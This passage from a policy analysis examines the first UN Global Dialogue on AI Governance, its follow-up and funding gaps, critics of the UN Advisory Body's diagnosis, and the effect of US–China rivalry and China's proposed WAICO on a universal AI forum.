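The meeting's formal product was a summary by the two co-chairs, published in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence": AI has great promise if countries build capacity and weigh the risks; persistent divides call for investment and cooperation; human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to any of these points. The summary is not an agreement between states, because the resolution assigned the drafting to the co-chairs.

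The national statements show less agreement on human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to them in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly. Leaving human rights out of a short speech doesn't amount to opposing them, but the omissions suggest that the co-chairs' third area of convergence is weaker than the summary implies. EJIL: Talk! saw more potential for commitments on universal access to AI technology and on the capacity to govern it, because this theme recurred across the statements.

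In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had suggested that the process aim for a more concrete result, a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" to move the system "from fragmentation to execution". The first meeting did not produce such a roadmap.

The ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, another of the 118, will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends using the Panel's findings to guide the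 consultations, and notes that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance.

The review may also determine whether the two bodies continue. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but specifies arrangements only for 2026 and 2027, and some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise understood that it had a mandate for just one more meeting. The Dialogue is not yet the stable forum for discussing AI that the Advisory Body had wanted.

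### Coordination

In Geneva, the organisers held a session called "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how existing processes could complement one another. The OECD (2026) had already submitted a paper on what it could contribute to the themes. These contacts are useful, but only a first step towards making the rules of different forums compatible. EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as a "potentially connective space", which fairly describes its progress so far.

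There may be more convergence on the science. Participants in the discussion after the summer's summits thought different forums were increasingly focusing on the same risks, partly because of the UN Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that began with the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs both, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. A shared list of risks could still help governments work on them together.

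Within the UN, the coordination gap looks much as the Advisory Body described it. The AI office it proposed would have supported the Panel and the Dialogue. The UN has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but Oweke reports that member states were unwilling to entrust it with the Panel's secretariat. They turned instead to the many agencies in the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI for expertise. This arrangement draws on more specialists, and UN entities supported each theme in Geneva. But Oweke also describes agencies competing for shrinking donor funds, fighting over mandates and lobbying governments to strengthen their own position at the expense of others.

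New initiatives also keep appearing. In the same month as the Dialogue, the ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 heads of state and government, UN agency heads and company executives. Its priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people still offline. That work may well be worthwhile, but the commission adds another forum with its own membership and agenda.

The 2025 resolution does not mandate the standards exchange. The Dialogue's topics include compatibility between governance approaches, and technical work continues elsewhere. At the ITU's summit that week, for instance, one workshop dealt with benchmarks for AI systems, and a Chinese research academy launched a separate initiative to pool resources for testing them. Such projects can help, but they do not provide the common register of definitions that the Advisory Body had in mind.

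### Money, capacity and follow-up

The 2025 resolution provides no new money. The UN Secretariat must support the Panel and the Dialogue from existing resources, though governments, companies and foundations may contribute, for example to pay for travel from developing countries. UN agencies may use the two bodies' work in their training and assistance programmes, within their own mandates and budgets. The resolution does not set up the capacity network, the global fund or the data framework.

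Calls for funding continued at the Dialogue. In its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for implementation "backed by financing & measurable progress". The co-chairs recorded similar calls for investment in computing power, data and skills, according to CADE. Governments were still discussing the shortage in much the same terms almost two years after the Advisory Body estimated the cost of a fund.

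Neither new body checks whether governments and companies keep their promises. The Panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence. Governments can share lessons in the Dialogue, but they do not have to report on their own commitments. The Panel plans a thematic brief on the effectiveness of governance instruments, which is the closest either body comes to follow-up. The brief could show which kinds of commitment work, but governments would still have to decide what to do about those that do not.

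## What do critics say the diagnosis gets wrong?

Critics of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI disagree about what it got wrong. Some think that AI governance was developing well without the UN at its centre. Others agree that governance is lacking but think the members avoided the hardest parts of the problem. Some also doubt whether a forum open to every country can achieve much while the leading AI powers compete.

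### Is there a deficit at all?

Kerry's doubts about the count of 118 countries were part of a broader objection that the leaked draft did not establish why governance had to be global and comprehensive. Kerry agreed that AI calls for cooperation between countries, but wrote that "global cooperation is not the same as global governance". In Kerry's view, the draft also did not name any task in managing risks or aligning national policies that nobody was already doing. Yet some of its proposals, such as a standards exchange that would evaluate technical standards as well as list them, sounded to Kerry like global rule-making.

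Kerry saw the "patchwork" as a strength and described it with two academic terms. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same issue, with none in charge of the others. The scholars Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources. Polycentric governance, associated with the economist Elinor Ostrom, means that many centres of decision-making act independently, try different approaches and learn from one another. Kerry used the terms almost interchangeably, but only the second implies that the arrangement works well, because institutions can overlap without learning from one another.

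Kerry's main example of success is the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A Japanese project in the G7 converged with talks between the United States and the EU, and with promises the White House had obtained from leading companies. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) extended the argument by comparing AI governance to the internet, where traffic takes another route if one hub fails. They argued that if one forum stalls, others can carry on, and that duplicated efforts become natural experiments. They acknowledged that the internet is also a warning, since engineers had to add security and privacy protections later.

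Few dispute that AI governance is a regime complex. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) described it as one, and Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that a regime complex was more likely to emerge than a single institution. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also used the term, and hoped that its proposed AI office would become the "glue" between the parts.

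It is harder to say whether a regime complex governs AI well. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements and found drawbacks to both centralised and separate institutions. Separate institutions can work against each other. For example, under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons from 1987, although these are potent greenhouse gases. The governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction.

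Large institutions are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues also warned that a badly designed central body could block better efforts, which they considered worse than fragmentation.

A more recent study, by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg (2025), coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions. According to the summary by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and is only weakly differentiated by function. The concentration in Europe supports the Advisory Body's finding on representation. The weak differentiation could mean either wasteful duplication or the useful redundancy that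 Kerry has in mind. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether the institutions' rules conflict, whether they take steps to complement each other, and whether they fill gaps unprompted, all of which Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring.

The Advisory Body's answer to Kerry is that selective groups undermine their own aims. Research partly supports this. Cihon and colleagues point out that poorer states struggle to pay for experts and travel when negotiations are held in many forums at once. Powerful states can also move a subject to whichever forum suits them. When developing countries wanted to discuss intellectual property in the UN's trade and development body, richer countries moved the subject first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization.

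Redundancy also protects only countries with access to several forums, so it may help France but offer very little to Fiji. In the Advisory Body's sample, 118 of 193 countries were party to none of the initiatives and 21 to only one, so 139 had no second forum if one failed. Some had regional alternatives, which the sample excludes.

Kerry's case is strongest for tasks that a few countries can do, such as writing a code of conduct for the companies that build the most advanced models. It is weaker for setting shared definitions or responding to cross-border incidents, where one country's absence can weaken the whole arrangement.

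### Did the remedy drift from the problem?

*The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), from Global Partners Digital (GPD), makes nearly the opposite criticism. GPD, which works on human rights and digital policy, had supported the members' work throughout the process. It had welcomed the interim report's principle that "form follows function", meaning that the members would decide what governance has to do before designing institutions. GPD thought they abandoned this principle in the final report and proposed mechanisms to fill gaps in the existing patchwork of governance. It feared that the new mechanisms would become irrelevant in such a crowded field.

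GPD particularly regretted the reduced emphasis on two of the interim report's seven functions: aligning the rules of different jurisdictions with international norms, and mediating between standards. It wanted the UN to be able to monitor risks and harmonise standards before widening access to AI.

GPD also feared that the proposed AI office would centralize decisions and give outsiders fewer ways to influence them. It expected the office to be in New York and to control most of the new processes. Digital policy at the UN had been spread across many agencies and forums, and under the Tunis Agenda of 2005, companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments.

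The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI attributed its caution to the lack of treaty obligations to enforce. This is a good reason for leaving out the most demanding functions, but it does not address GPD's main complaint, because governments can align norms and compare standards without a treaty.

A better reply is that the members did not drop these functions altogether. They wanted the policy dialogue to promote compatible rules based on human rights, and they suggested that an international agency could one day verify compliance with safety standards developed through the exchange. The soft functions could therefore lead to harder ones, but the members did not set the timetable GPD had hoped for.

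Member states did not create the proposed AI office, so the centralisation that critics feared has not happened. They also did not create the standards exchange, which makes the neglect of shared standards a more serious problem in the system they built than in the one the Advisory Body proposed.

### Do the gaps describe seats rather than power?

Even full representation might change little if the important decisions are made elsewhere. Timcke, a researcher at the think tank Research ICT Africa, argued in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”* (2024) that the Advisory Body drew attention away from the material basis of AI: where the data centres are, which laws apply to them and who has the right to control them. He doubted that appeals to shared commitments could settle such matters. He thought the members had avoided directly addressing the role of capital,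 and wanted a more concerted effort to direct investment to the global South. He also called the decision to set weapons aside a "significant error".

Timcke is right about how the recommendations treat weapons, but not about the text as a whole. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI included a full page on military AI. It said machines should not make decisions to kill and called for a clear ban on using AI to select and engage targets autonomously. It also urged states to act on calls to complete negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty by 2026. However, none of its seven recommendations would have created an institution to pursue these goals, and member states then excluded military AI from the new bodies' work.

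The members also worried about the concentration of wealth and decision-making among a handful of developers, and 74 per cent of the experts they polled were concerned or very concerned about inequalities arising from control of AI. They suggested that the dialogue hold workshops on using competition law against concentrated power, but left enforcement to national and regional authorities.

The count of 118 cannot measure this kind of power because it leaves out companies. It also doesn't track the resources of the countries it covers. Kerry and colleagues cite estimates of total AI investment of $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China, and $46 billion in France and Germany combined, but France and Germany were each party to all seven initiatives in the sample and China to only two. A country could endorse all seven initiatives without gaining a data centre or any influence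 over when a company releases a model.

Counting states is still useful. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that states remain the decisive actors in setting agendas, negotiating texts and implementing non-binding commitments, even when companies and civil society participate. The count is therefore some guide to who can shape international commitments, but very little guide to who controls the technology. Governments can exert some control by regulating the companies in their jurisdiction, but most of the 118 countries have no leading developer to regulate.

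Companies can also choose which forums to engage with. Cihon and colleagues noted that leading firms had joined the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN forums the same priority. Adding more governments to a forum that companies can neglect would improve representation but do little about control.

The implementation gap the Advisory Body identified is closer to Timcke's concern, because it covers computing power, data and money. Timcke borrows a test from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wrote that some sacrifices are so modest that the rich could not reasonably refuse them. The proposed global fund seems to pass, since its upper estimate was less than 1 per cent of a year's private investment in AI. Member states have not created it, which supports Timcke's pessimism about redistribution, though governments are more at fault than the diagnosis.

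### Can a universal forum work without the leading powers?

At the UN in September 2025, the US government rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. It still endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration in February 2026 and sent a White House adviser to the Global Dialogue in July. But CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes US federal policy as driven primarily by the race with China.

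The United States resisted new AI institutions before the current administration's statement at the UN. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and Cihon and colleagues write that a US veto in the G7 pushed the negotiations into the OECD. They expected the states that lead in AI to be among those most opposed to global regulation.

They also argued that it is difficult for an agreement to have both many members and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the US president could join without Senate approval, but the United States left anyway. A universal AI forum could likewise weaken its rules to attract the United States and still fail to keep it as a member.

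Chatham House judges that competition between the United States and China has brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill, and that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries. "Standstill" fairly describes progress towards binding rules, but it is too strong for the discussions themselves, since delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva.

#### China's alternative

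The Advisory Body warned that poor coordination could split the world into "disconnected and incompatible" governance regimes. An early test of that warning is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. It would have its headquarters in Shanghai, admit any sovereign state and focus on development and access to AI.

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared its proposed design with 14 other institutions and agreements. They scored how strongly each emphasises various principles, from 0 to 1. They then calculated each one's orientation by adding its scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting those for rights and safety, which gives a possible range of −2 to +3. They also rated how open each one's membership is and how much attention it gives to closing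 the global divide in AI.

| Institution or agreement | Orientation | Openness (0–1) | Development (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| UNESCO ethics recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Bletchley Declaration | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
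| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

They conclude that WAICO would occupy an empty position, as a standing organisation that is open to all and puts development first. They think it would anchor a "second pole" in AI governance. The position is less empty than they suggest, because UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state and has a positive score. They acknowledge that other readers might score the documents differently, and that they could judge WAICO only by its stated intentions.

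The scores do support one of the Advisory Body's observations. None of the eight Western or like-minded initiatives in the comparison received the top score for development, and six received zero. Countries that care most about access to AI therefore have reason to be interested in an alternative.

But a second pole would create an incompatible regime only if the two sides' rules conflicted, so that a developer or government could not follow both. As of June 2026, WAICO had a host city and a statement of purpose but no public charter, budget or voting rules. Guey and colleagues thought it would most plausibly serve as a place for developing countries to agree on positions to take to other forums. They also noted that Chinese statements present the UN as the main venue for global rules.

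Their paper predicts that WAICO's members will mostly be developing countries, that it will impose no political conditions on entry, and that few of its members will also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Such a membership would show that states are sorting themselves into separate institutions, but confirming the Advisory Body's more serious prediction would require evidence of conflicting rules.

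#### The case for meeting anyway

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argued that rivalry makes a universal forum more useful, because the UN's predictable procedures let countries that distrust each other keep talking and perhaps moderate "dangerous contestation".

This is a reasonable defence of the existing bodies. The Scientific Panel can publish its assessment without Washington's approval, and other governments can compare policies while the United States sends only an adviser. A forum that cannot make binding rules also loses less from a major power's reluctance than a regulator would.

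The defence does not extend to stronger measures. The Advisory Body's own reasoning about red lines implies that either the United States or China could make a prohibition unenforceable by not joining it. Kerry and colleagues likewise see no prospect of a broader consensus on military AI unless those two countries agree first.

### Where the critics contradict one another

The Advisory Body could not have satisfied all these critics. Kerry found its diagnosis too ambitious and thought the standards exchange went too far. GPD and Timcke found its response too timid, and GPD wanted more work on common norms. Timcke thought a patchwork helps powerful countries and companies pursue their interests, while Kerry saw it as the most adaptable way to govern a fast-changing technology.

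Kerry and GPD both preferred the interim report's focus on functions, and both distrusted a central UN office with a large role in policy, but they disagreed about what the UN should do first. Kerry wanted it to concentrate on access and capacity-building, while GPD wanted risk monitoring and common standards to come before access. Timcke's demand for investment in the global South is closer to Kerry's priority, but Timcke wanted to challenge existing inequalities much more directly.

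The problem of the leading powers is greatest for critics who wanted stronger measures. Washington can tolerate a panel that only publishes evidence and a dialogue that only produces a summary, but binding standards or a serious redistribution of computing power would need the active consent of the governments and companies with the most to give up.
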